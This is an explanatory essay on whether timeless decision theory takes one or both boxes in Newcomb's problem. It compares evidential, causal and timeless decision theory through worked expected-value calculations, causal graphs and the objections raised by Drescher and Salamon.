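# Does Timeless Decision Theory Collapse into Two-Boxing? Counterfactuals and Logically Identical Agents in Newcomb's Problem

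## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does a decision theory have to suppose?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose among options whose outcomes are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

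| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (box full) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice ever since. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2009 and 2010 to defend one-boxing. In his version of the problem, the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy. An agent who follows TDT chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it runs. Whether such an agent takes one box depends on how we interpret "as though", and under some interpretations it takes both. This difficulty is easier to see by comparing TDT with the two older theories Yudkowsky hoped to replace, because TDT takes most of its method from one of them.

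The usual case for two-boxing appeals to dominance. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, and nothing the agent does now will change whether the million is in the box.

Dominance reasoning needs a restriction, though, or it licenses nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that if he is going to pass the exam then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail then studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. The mistake is that studying changes his chance of passing. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, writes the restriction into the principle. An agent should choose act A2 over act A1 if there is some proposition H such that

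- the agent is certain of having no present influence over whether H is true;
- the agent strictly prefers every A2 outcome in which H is true to every A1 outcome in which H is true;
- the agent has the same strict preference among the outcomes in which H is false.

If H is "the opaque box is full", Newcomb's problem meets all three conditions, while the student's exam fails the first. Even some two-boxers think the dominance principle is too strong. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to it and argue for two-boxing from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value. A one-boxer who refuted the dominance principle would therefore still have to answer this other argument.

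### Valuing an act by supposing it done

Most decision theories evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and assessing how good the world then looks. Elga calls such theories "suppositional" and gives their general form. Supposing act A turns the agent's probabilities P into revised probabilities P_A, in which A is certain. The value of A is the average value of the possible worlds, weighted by P_A. Suppositional theories can use the same P and assign the same values to outcomes, yet differ in the rule for getting from P to P_A.

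Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey formulated in 1965, uses ordinary conditional probability. To suppose one-boxing is to keep only the possibilities in which the agent takes one box and rescale their probabilities so that they sum to one. This is what the agent would do on learning that it had one-boxed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice it faces, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing. Counting value in dollars:

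- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the observation that evidence and influence can come apart. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads as well, but the first toss does nothing to the second. In a letter of 1972 Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if the agent were to do A, then S would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Take the counterfactual "if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Since the act does not cause the prediction, the probability of this counterfactual is simply the probability that the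 prediction was one-boxing, and the same holds for the counterfactual about taking both. The agent carries a single probability that the box is full through both calculations. Say it is 1%:

- one-boxing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The 1% is arbitrary. With any other figure, two-boxing would still be worth exactly $1,000 more, so the calculation restates the dominance argument in terms of expected value.

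With these numbers, EDT and CDT both give two-boxing an expected value of $11,000. They differ only on one-boxing, where EDT raises the probability that the box is full to 99% and CDT keeps it at 1%.

In general, let p₁ be the probability that the box is full once the agent supposes one-boxing, and p₂ the probability once it supposes two-boxing. One-boxing is worth p₁ × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So on any suppositional theory, one-boxing is worth more exactly when p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001. The philosopher David Lewis derived this threshold for EDT in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. A predictor that is equally accurate about both choices only needs an accuracy above 50.05% to exceed it. Under CDT, p₁ and p₂ are equal, so two-boxing is worth more however accurate the predictor is.

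Elga also points out that replacing the conditional in a counterfactual version of CDT with a different one that meets a few weak constraints gives another suppositional theory. TDT is roughly such a theory, since its agent supposes something about the output of a computation. The question about TDT, in terms of p₁ and p₂, is then whether supposing a different output changes the probability that the predictor filled the box.

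### Causal graphs and intervention

"What would happen if the agent did A" is vague, and versions of CDT make it precise in different ways. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that CDT's founders all valued acts by counterfactuals but disagreed about how to interpret the counterfactuals and how much these settle. Brian Skyrms, for example, distrusted the ordinary English "would" and stipulated a reading on which everything stays fixed except the choice and whatever it causally influences. Causal graphs provide a procedure for applying this reading.

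A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly helps to determine the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the formalism, and Yudkowsky builds TDT on it. Newcomb's problem can be drawn with three nodes: the agent's disposition (its state of mind when the predictor examined it), the prediction, and the act.

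prediction ← disposition → act

The agent's disposition determines both the prediction and the act. The two match because they have this common cause, and neither causes the other.

In this example, the agent is unsure of its own disposition and gives one-boxing and two-boxing 50% each. Its act always follows its disposition, and the predictor reads that disposition correctly 99% of the time. Before we suppose either act, the probability that the box is full is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is 50%.

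EDT supposes that the agent one-boxes by treating the act as news. This news is evidence about everything connected to the act, including its causes. If the agent one-boxes, it must have been disposed to one-box, so the box is 99% likely to be full, compared with 1% if the agent two-boxes.

An intervention works differently. It has three steps:

1. Set the act node to "one-box" by hand.
2. Cut the arrow that runs from the disposition into the act, because the disposition no longer determines the act.
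3. Recompute the descendants of the act, meaning the nodes one can reach from it by following arrows forwards, and leave every other node alone.

The prediction is not a descendant of the act. With the arrow from disposition to act removed, the act gives no information about the disposition, which stays at 50–50. The box is therefore 50% likely to be full whether the act is set to "one-box" or "two-box", so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent is instead almost certain that it has a two-boxing disposition, the chance of a full box falls towards 1%, and the values approach the $10,000 and $11,000 of the earlier calculation.

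By stipulation, the agent's act always follows its disposition. Yet when the agent evaluates one-boxing by intervention, it assigns half the probability to cases in which it has a two-boxing disposition but takes one box anyway, and it knows these cases will not occur. Defenders of CDT accept this because they think counterfactuals are for asking about something that doesn't happen while leaving the past as it was. Lewis explicitly sets aside "back-tracking" counterfactuals, in which one reasons from a different act to a different history that would have led to it.

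The result depends on which node in the graph we intervene on. Intervening on the agent's disposition would also affect the prediction, which is a descendant of the disposition, so the box would be 99% or 1% likely to be full, depending on which disposition we set. TDT uses the same fact about graphs, but intervenes on the agent's computation.

The same structure can arise without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, observed that when the players are psychological twins who know they think alike, each faces a Newcomb problem, with the other twin's act in place of the prediction. Cooperating is strong evidence that the other twin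 cooperates but does nothing to cause it, so EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours refusing. A theory about agents that run the same computation has to cover this case.

Elga shows that in some cases an agent cannot hold fixed everything it has no influence over when it supposes an act. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws of nature hold without exception, and let the agent be more than 50% confident of D. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that, together with D, it entails that the agent raises its hand now. The agent has no causal influence over the laws or over the state of the world in 1900, so its probabilities for D and for H should each stay the same whichever act it supposes. If it supposes that it raises its hand, H is true in every possibility where D is true, so D can be at most as probable as H. If it supposes that it keeps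 its hand down, H is false in every possibility where D is true, so D can be at most as probable as the falsehood of H. Since the probabilities of H and its falsehood sum to one, D can be at most 50% likely, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is more than 50% confident of it.

In such a case, every suppositional theory has to let the supposed act change the probability of something the agent cannot cause, because some suppositions about a deterministic agent have to change either the past or the laws. The standard Newcomb's problem doesn't force this on CDT, which can hold the prediction fixed without contradiction. But Elga's case makes it harder to object to a rival theory merely because its suppositions change the past.

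### If two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich?

One-boxers point out that, with a predictor this good, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. They argue that a theory of rational choice looks bad if its followers predictably end up poor.

Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The million was not there when they chose, so they did the best they could by taking the thousand. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the irrational act does not cause the reward.

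The causal theorist gives the same reply even if the predictor is infallible. Some one-boxers hold that with a perfect predictor the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The causal theorist agrees that the one-boxer is certain to get the million, but answers that she would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Causal decision theorists can also accept much of the complaint. They can agree that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor, and can still shape the disposition it will examine, should become a one-boxer. In the graph, the disposition causes the prediction, so a person who changes the disposition before the prediction is made also affects the prediction. They maintain only that once the prediction has been made, the rational act is to take both boxes, even if the person failed to prepare properly.

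Lewis does not think that his reply should convince a one-boxer. He asks whether a follower of EDT has to accept the moral about rewarded irrationality. Suppose that from now on the predictor leaves a million only when it foresees the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, and that the agent knows this policy and trusts the prediction. This supposition contradicts itself, because once the agent expects one of the choices to come with a million, that choice clears the 0.001 threshold and is therefore rational by EDT's standard. A predictor can therefore enrich people who are irrational by EDT's standard only by surprising them. Lewis calls the result a standoff, since followers of EDT can consistently go on treating the two-boxers' poverty as proof of error, and two-boxers can consistently go on denying that it is.

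His argument relies on very little that is special to EDT. It requires that when we suppose an act, we also suppose a matching prediction, so defenders of any other theory with that feature can answer the two-boxer in the same way.

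## How does timeless decision theory arrive at taking one box?

TDT intervenes on the output of the computation that produces the physical act, rather than on the act itself, as CDT does. A predictor may have worked out that same output in advance. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarizes the theory in one instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". This includes the output of every other instance or simulation of the same computation.

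In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output depends on the numbers one feeds in. 678 × 987 is a computation because its numbers are already fixed, so it has the same output wherever anyone runs it.

### The formula

An agent who follows TDT picks the action A for which this sum is largest:

Σ_O Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

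- O ranges over the possible outcomes, and Utility(O) measures how much the agent values each. The sum is an ordinary expected utility.
- The arrow □→ stands for a counterfactual, "if the left side were so, the right side would be so", which Yudkowsky evaluates by intervening on the node on the left.
- "This computation" is the evaluation of this very formula. A program can refer to itself in this way through a construction that goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel.
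- "Rest of universe" is what the agent takes as given while it evaluates each option. Exactly what that covers is unclear, and the verdict in Newcomb's problem turns out to depend on it.

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows that TDT and the older theories, EDT and CDT, all maximize the same expected utility and differ only in how they modify the causal graph beforehand. EDT leaves the graph unchanged. CDT cuts the arrows into the act. TDT adds a node above the act for the output of the agent's decision algorithm, and draws arrows from it to every other node that represents the same algorithm. It then treats the new node as the decision and proceeds exactly as CDT would. Altair describes these additions as an addendum to CDT.

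### Two calculators

An example with two envelopes motivates the extra node. Suppose the envelopes contain copies of the same letter and leave Earth, one for Mars and one for Venus. For someone who has not read the letter, the contents are correlated, since opening one envelope reveals what is in the other. Neither envelope affects the other, but the letter is their common cause. Someone who read the letter before it left learns nothing about the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one. Knowledge of the common cause "screens off" each envelope from the other.

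In a causal graph, if neither of two variables causes the other, we know the state of all their common ancestors, and we have not observed anything that both influence, then our remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of our uncertainty about the other.

We can replace the envelopes with two calculators, each set to multiply 123 by 456. We have inspected both machines completely before they leave, so we know their physical state, but we have not done the multiplication ourselves. In a purely physical graph, the common ancestors of the two displays are the factory and whatever else shaped the machines, and we already know everything we could learn from these. The graph therefore implies that our guesses about the two displays should be independent. But they aren't, because if the display on Mars reads 56,088, we know that the one on Venus does too.

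Altair proves that no hidden physical link would help. Let s₁ and s₂ be the states of the two machines, o₁ and o₂ their outputs, and c any physical factor that made the states alike. Summing over the possible values of c gives

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

The factor c drops out because it can only affect the outputs through the states, and we know the states. What remains is our ignorance of the product. So Yudkowsky adds a logical node for the product, with an arrow to each display:

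Mars display ← 123 × 456 → Venus display

Seeing one display is now evidence about the product, and the product predicts the other display.

The 2010 paper uses bets to show the error caused by omitting the logical node. In its example, calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both compute 678 × 987, and a trustworthy source has said that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, each with a probability of 50%. Without a logical node, the calculated probability that Mongolia displays 669,186 while Neptune displays 669,168 is 25%. A bet that pays $100 on this combination would then be worth $25, but nobody who trusts the calculators would pay even ten cents for it.

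Altair objects to replacing the logical node with a single variable for both displays, because the displays are different physical things and one of the machines might have a faulty carry mechanism. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a similar case with three slightly unreliable calculators, two of which show 56,088 and the third 56,086. We would treat all three results as evidence about one correct answer, just as we treat several effects of a hidden cause as evidence about that cause.

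Yudkowsky argues that decisions force us to assign probabilities to products we haven't calculated, though some statisticians would object that a product is not random, so giving it a probability of 50% makes no sense. He imagines a person who must choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person gambles on the product, and so treats it as uncertain. For Yudkowsky, the node represents the reasoner's ignorance, not a physical effect of numbers on calculators. This ignorance follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as ignorance about physical causes. A reasoner who saw every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need the node.

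### From the calculators to Newcomb's problem

TDT treats the agent's own decision as another unknown output of a known computation. To make the predictor concrete, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a mind that runs on a computer in surroundings that experimenters can reproduce exactly. At 7 a.m. they copy Andy and his surroundings and run the copy through the problem. They fill the opaque box if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. Andy chooses. Andy and the copy hear the same recording, which tells them that the experimenters have already filled the box or left it empty.

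An observer could inspect Andy's entire state at 7 a.m. without knowing what he would choose, and would still expect the copy's choice to match his. This is the calculators' situation again, so the graph needs a logical node:

box ← copy's choice ← output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

The procedure is then:

1. Draw the physical causal graph of the problem.
2. Add a node for the output of the agent's decision computation, with an arrow to each physical instance of it.
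3. Take as given what the agent knows about the starting state of the computation, such as its beliefs and desires, and cut the arrows into the logical node.
4. Set the logical node to one of the options.
5. Recompute all of its descendants, including any that lie in the past, and work out the expected utility.
6. Do the same for each other option, and output the option with the highest expected utility.

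If the node is set to "one-box", the copy takes one box, so the experimenters fill the opaque box, and Andy takes it and gets $1,000,000. If the node is set to "two-box", the copy takes both boxes, so the experimenters leave the opaque box empty, and Andy gets $1,000. The probability that the opaque box is full is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, a difference far above the 0.001 that one-boxing requires. The computation therefore outputs "one-box" in both Andy and the copy.

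The predictor here is perfect because it runs the computation itself. For a predictor that is accurate but imperfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He admits this is somewhat ad hoc.

Yudkowsky argues that CDT requires Andy to imagine something absurd when he evaluates one-boxing. Because CDT holds the prediction fixed, Andy has to picture a world in which he takes one box and his copy takes two, although both run the same computation. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. TDT also requires Andy to imagine impossible worlds, because a deterministic computation has only one output, so every option except the one he finally chooses was impossible all along. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that Andy doesn't yet know which of TDT's imagined worlds are impossible, whereas he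 can see the contradiction between his choice and his copy's while he is imagining it.

Altair applies the same procedure to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the other player in the predictor's place. The logical node has an arrow to the agent's act and another to the opponent's act, since the opponent may also run TDT. A separate node represents any other algorithm the opponent might run. Suppose the agent gets 4 if only it defects, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 if only it cooperates. Suppose also that the opponent runs TDT with probability q and otherwise acts independently of the agent.

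- If the opponent runs TDT, it does whatever the agent does, so cooperating yields 3 and refusing yields 2.
- If it doesn't, refusing is better by 1 whatever the opponent does.

Cooperating is therefore better overall by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates if q is above one half. It does not cooperate with an opponent who is certain to cooperate regardless. TDT favours cooperating only to the extent that the two choices depend on the same output.

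### Why cut the node from its parents?

Once the logical node is in the graph, it may seem that the agent could simply suppose that its computation has a given output and draw every conclusion that follows. Gary Drescher, the author of *Good and Real*, a book on the philosophy of choice and determinism, gave an example of what goes wrong. An agent has actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, and each is worth its own number. The agent considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. It then considers A6:

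"Suppose I choose A6. I always choose an action with the highest value, and I know that A7 is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7."

But A6 is worth 6. The inference is valid, but it reaches a false conclusion because it combines the true premise that the agent maximizes utility with the supposition that the agent does something a maximizer would not do. Drescher concludes that an agent has to set aside some of what it knows when it supposes an act. If it sets aside the value of A6, it concludes that A6 is worth at least 7, but if it sets aside its own rationality instead, it can go on valuing A6 at 6.

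The mistake is dangerous when the stakes are higher. A pedestrian who crosses only when the road is safe could suppose that she crosses, infer that the road must be safe, and step out.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), his answer to Drescher, Yudkowsky prevents this by cutting the arrows to the logical node from its parents. Those parents are the starting conditions of the calculation, including the values it compares. With the arrows cut, setting the output to A6 doesn't change the agent's beliefs about those values, so the value of A6 stays at 6. The agent recomputes only what lies downstream of the output.

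The cut blocks an inference that is reasonable in other settings. If the agent chose, then lost its memory, and a reliable witness told it that it had picked A6, it should conclude that A6 had looked best. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If we learn that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did. If we ask what would have happened had Oswald not fired, the usual answer is that nobody would have shot Kennedy. Deliberation needs the second kind of reasoning. Yudkowsky adds that the cut may also prevent an infinite regress, in which the formula would have to model its own output to decide what to output.

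Wei Dai, whose work led to updateless decision theory, doubted that any of this required causal graphs. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he explained that his procedure simulates the world with "return A6" in place of the agent and reads off the utility, so it doesn't lead to the false conclusion about A6. Yudkowsky answered that this works for an agent that can run everything outside itself as a program. An agent that is physically part of the world it models has no clear boundary at which to make the substitution, and needs some rule about which inferences to allow.

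### The chewing-gum problem

An agent that updated its beliefs about everything correlated with its choice would take one box, but it would also make bad medical decisions. Philosophers test for this with a family of cases called Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's example about King Solomon. In the best-known variant, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Since smoking really does cause cancer, Yudkowsky prefers an invented case in which a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum, and gum protects against the abscesses. The death rates are as follows.

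| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Chewing helps with or without the gene, but it is also a sign of having the gene. To see how the theories compare, suppose that half the population carries the gene and half wants gum. Of those who want gum, 90% carry the gene, compared with 10% of the rest, and until now people have chewed exactly when they wanted to. Here are the results for an agent who wants gum:

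| | Chance of gene if chewing | Chance of gene if not | Chance of death if chewing | Chance of death if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 90% | 10% | 80.9% | 19.8% |
| CDT | 50% | 50% | 48.5% | 55% |
| TDT | 90% | 90% | 80.9% | 90.2% |

EDT, in its simple form, recommends against chewing gum, even though chewing is protective, because abstaining would be good news about the gene. CDT and TDT both recommend chewing. TDT does so because the agent knows that it wants gum, and this desire is part of the starting state that step 3 takes as given. The desire already provides any evidence about the gene that chewing could provide, so it screens off the gene from the choice. Because the gene is not a descendant of the logical node, its probability stays at 90% whichever option the agent supposes.

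Yudkowsky objects that CDT's row gives the right advice but rests on a wrong prediction, because someone who chews gum in this population does not have a 50% chance of carrying the gene. This criticism applies only to an agent that starts from the population average. A CDT agent can update on its own cravings before it intervenes, and it would then get the same figures as TDT.

Followers of EDT can also appeal to the craving. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices the "tickle" of desire already has the bad news, so acting on the desire adds no more. But he then extended this defence to agents who cannot observe their own motives, and concluded that EDT would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. TDT has to avoid the same result, since it too conditions on everything the agent knows about itself.

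Complete knowledge of the two calculators' physical state did not make their displays independent. Similarly, complete knowledge of Andy's state at 7 a.m. tells us everything his choice could tell us about his genes, but it leaves his choice and the copy's correlated. The gene lies upstream of Andy's computation, while the copy's choice lies downstream of its output. This is TDT's candidate answer to a challenge in Nozick's original paper, which asked one-boxers to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like Solomon's that would justify following dominance only in the latter.

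A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to Drescher pointed out that people's desires might not reveal much about whether they have the gene. Perhaps everyone wants to smoke and the gene only makes the desire stronger, so a person who feels the desire can't tell whether it has the strength the gene produces. Smoking is still the better option under TDT despite this uncertainty, because the gene is not a descendant of the logical node and so has the same probability under both options.

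The 2010 paper also reaches this verdict with another argument, in which carriers of the gene run one decision computation and everyone else runs another. Non-carriers avoid gum, and a carrier named Louie wonders whether he should too. If he supposes that his computation has a different output, he has to suppose the same for all carriers. Nobody would then chew gum, so avoiding it would no longer be a sign of good health, and the only remaining difference would be that carriers had lost their protection.

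### Does the graph assume the answer?

Drescher admired the theory but suspected it assumes what it should prove. In his comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that the crux of Newcomb's problem is how to justify one of two inferences over the other. A one-boxer reasons, "If I take both boxes, so does the simulation," while a two-boxer reasons, "If I take both boxes, the simulation need not match me, though in fact it does." A theory that alters every instance of the computation together stipulates the one-boxer's inference. Drescher thought the objection would matter more when the agent and the predictor's model were only roughly alike.

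Yudkowsky replied that the facts of the problem determine the causal graph. The prediction comes before the choice and correlates with it, but neither causes the other. The correlation persists even when the agent has inspected its own source code and the predictor's. By the rules of causal graphs, the prediction and the choice must then have a common ancestor that the agent has not observed, and the only remaining candidate is the unknown output of the agent's known computation. He invited critics to produce a different causal graph that fits the same data.

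This answers part of the charge. The argument from the calculators is about belief, and even someone with no interest in one-boxing has reason to accept it. But it only supports including the logical node in the graph, not intervening on it. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole graph and still intervene on the physical act, cutting the arrow into it from the logical node. The box's contents are not a descendant of the act, so two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. Yudkowsky himself says that using these diagrams does not commit anyone to TDT's way of choosing.

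Yudkowsky therefore needs separate arguments for intervening on the logical node. One is that CDT's suppositions contain a visible contradiction. Another is that a causal agent can mispredict what follows from its own choice. Suppose the predictor has filled the box for 63 of the last 100 people, and a causal agent who is unsure what it will choose puts the chance of a full box at 63%. Now add a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. The agent expects to gain $215 on average from the bet. But an accurate predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both, so the agent loses its $100. Yudkowsky concedes that an agent can avoid this mistake by working out in advance what it will do, but TDT gets the prediction right without this step.

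Yudkowsky also gives the causal theorist's answer, which is that the proper test of "what if I took one box?" is to have some outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the one-box button for a person who would have taken both. That person would get nothing, as CDT predicts. Each side has an experiment that confirms its own counterfactual. No experiment can settle which counterfactual should guide choice, because each theory correctly predicts the result of the act its followers perform, and the theories disagree about the acts not performed. Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that TDT's followers leave with the million, and two-boxers can already answer that with Lewis's reply.

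Drescher's own proposal, "metacircular" decision theory, was meant to derive the counterfactual instead of stipulating it. The agent chooses which facts to hold fixed by asking which choice of facts would lead to the best outcome, and repeats the question until the answer is stable. Yudkowsky objected in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the agent already needs a theory to judge what "leads to" the best outcome. An agent that starts with CDT at 7 a.m. would settle on reasoning like TDT about predictors who examine it after 7 a.m. and like CDT about those who examined it earlier, because no change it makes at 7 a.m. can physically affect the earlier examinations.

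TDT also depends on where one draws the logical nodes, and nobody has a general method for that. In Altair's account, TDT would search a large causal graph for nodes that carry out the same calculation, group them, and give each group a logical parent. He lists as open problems how to recognize those groups and what probabilities to attach to the new arrows.

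## Which readings of its counterfactual make it take both boxes?

TDT takes one box because its causal graph has an arrow from the output of the agent's computation to the prediction. The claim that it collapses into two-boxing is best stated as a claim about its formula. The formula's wording allows at least one interpretation on which the opaque box is equally likely to be full whether the agent sets the output to "one-box" or "two-box". On that interpretation, the agent takes both boxes for the same reason a causal decision theorist does.

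A stronger claim is that TDT, as Yudkowsky intended it, takes both boxes in the standard problem. But the reference page on TDT at LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate took place, describes the theory as taking one box (Abram Demski last edited the page in February 2025). In the page's informal account of the counterfactual, the agent should act as if its decision could determine what a simulation of it does or, more generally, what the predictor forecasts. The page criticizes TDT for a different reason, which it calls the theory's fundamental mistake. A TDT agent updates on its observations before it calculates expected utility, so it considers the consequences of its policy only in the "current branch" of events. The page treats functional decision theory as TDT's replacement.

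The charge that TDT's verdicts depend on an unsettled definition comes from Drescher. His *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) describes a variant with transparent boxes and a digit of pi, in which Yudkowsky's definition of logical dependence seems to lead TDT to take both boxes. In the discussion that followed, Drescher told Yudkowsky that the theory gives "wildly different answers" depending on what "depends" means, and Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. A few months earlier, though, Drescher had called TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own.

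### The condition for two-boxing

One-boxing has the higher expected value only if p₁, the probability of a full box when the agent supposes one-boxing, exceeds p₂, its counterpart for two-boxing, by more than 0.001. We can work out from the rules of causal graphs when the difference must be zero:

1. To suppose an option, the agent sets some node N and cuts every arrow into it.
2. Any path that still connects N to the box must therefore begin with an arrow out of N.
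3. If every arrow along the path points forwards, the box is a descendant of N.
4. If some arrow points backwards, the path contains a node where two arrows meet head to head. Such a path carries no information unless the agent has observed that node or something downstream of it.

If the box is not a descendant of N and the agent has observed nothing downstream of N, then p₁ and p₂ are equal, and two-boxing beats one-boxing by exactly $1,000 whatever their shared value.

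TDT collapses into two-boxing only if it almost completely rules out a link between its output and the prediction. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent gives probability q to the prediction being a descendant of its output in the graph. If it is, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01. If it isn't, the two are equal. Averaging over the two possibilities, p₁ − p₂ is 0.98q, which passes the threshold once q exceeds about 0.1%. Even an agent that puts q at only 1% would give up $1,000 by one-boxing for an expected gain of $9,800. This averaging works for an agent that is unsure what kind of predictor it faces, but not for one that is unsure what TDT's formula means, because the formula has no rule for averaging over its own interpretations.

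A case from the comments on Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, shows that the result can depend on what the agent believes about the predictor. The predictor looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot has always marked people with a mental dysfunction that makes them answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot has always marked people with working brains, all of whom have taken both boxes. The predictor's record is excellent, but the commenter who proposed the case thought that someone with a blue dot should take both boxes, since choosing differently wouldn't change the dot. A reply pointed out that TDT's counterfactual depends on how the predictor got its rule about blue dots. If the predictor computed the rule in a way that depends on how agents like this one choose, then it would have filled the box for a blue dot if such agents one-boxed. If the rule has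 some other origin, the box would still be empty.

### Which node does the agent set?

Salamon's post is about the more general problem of what it means to ask what would happen if the agent did something it won't do. She starts with an example that the philosopher Nelson Goodman used to show why counterfactuals need a rule. Yesterday someone ate a piece of butter that nobody had ever heated. We want to say that if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted. But suppose "if A, then B" means only that A is false or B is true. Then it is equally correct to say that if someone had heated the butter to 150°F, it would not have melted, because nobody heated it.

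Pearl's method of intervention supplies a rule, but only once we have decided which nodes to set. Salamon admits that she is sweeping under the carpet the step from an English sentence to a list of nodes. For an agent's own choice, she finds at least three plausible candidates:

- **The action.** The agent sets its physical act, as in causal decision theory, and takes both boxes.
- **The innards.** The agent sets the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The predictor scanned this circuitry, so different innards would have led to a different prediction, and the agent takes one box.
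- **The algorithm's output.** The agent sets the output of the mathematical computation that it is an instance of, as in TDT. The same output determines what an accurate predictor believes, so again the agent takes one box.

The last two differ in a Prisoner's Dilemma against Clippy, an AI that has unrelated goals and cannot scan the agent. An agent that sets its innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause Clippy to cooperate. An agent that sets its algorithm's output cooperates if it thinks Clippy is likely enough to be running the same algorithm.

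Another reply under the post explained that an agent of this kind also imagines its innards having been different from some particular moment. If that moment comes before the scan, the prediction depends on the innards, and the agent takes one box. If it comes after the scan, the prediction stays the same, so the agent takes both boxes.

The table below applies the condition to the possible interpretations of TDT and, for comparison, to Salamon's innards. The predictor is 99% accurate, and before the agent supposes anything, it thinks the box is 50% likely to be full.

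| What the agent sets | p₁ | p₂ | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its physical act | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| The output of this instance alone | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| The logical output, with the box's contents held fixed as part of the "rest of universe" | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
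| The logical output, with the predictor's copy as a descendant | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| Its innards, from before the scan | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

If the counterfactual sets the physical act, TDT is just CDT. The single-instance reading is closer to TDT's wording. "This computation yields A" could refer to the abstract computation or to the particular run of it in the agent's head. If it refers to the run, the agent supposes a different output for that run and holds the copy's output fixed.

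An agent that sets its own instance's output is in effect asking what would happen if its hardware malfunctioned. Another commenter on Salamon's post wanted TDT to allow for a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's machine, so that the machine's output differs from that of the computation it was supposed to run. The cosmic ray cannot change the abstract computation's output, so we can infer nothing from the fault about the copy, which ran earlier on another machine. The prediction would therefore be unaffected.

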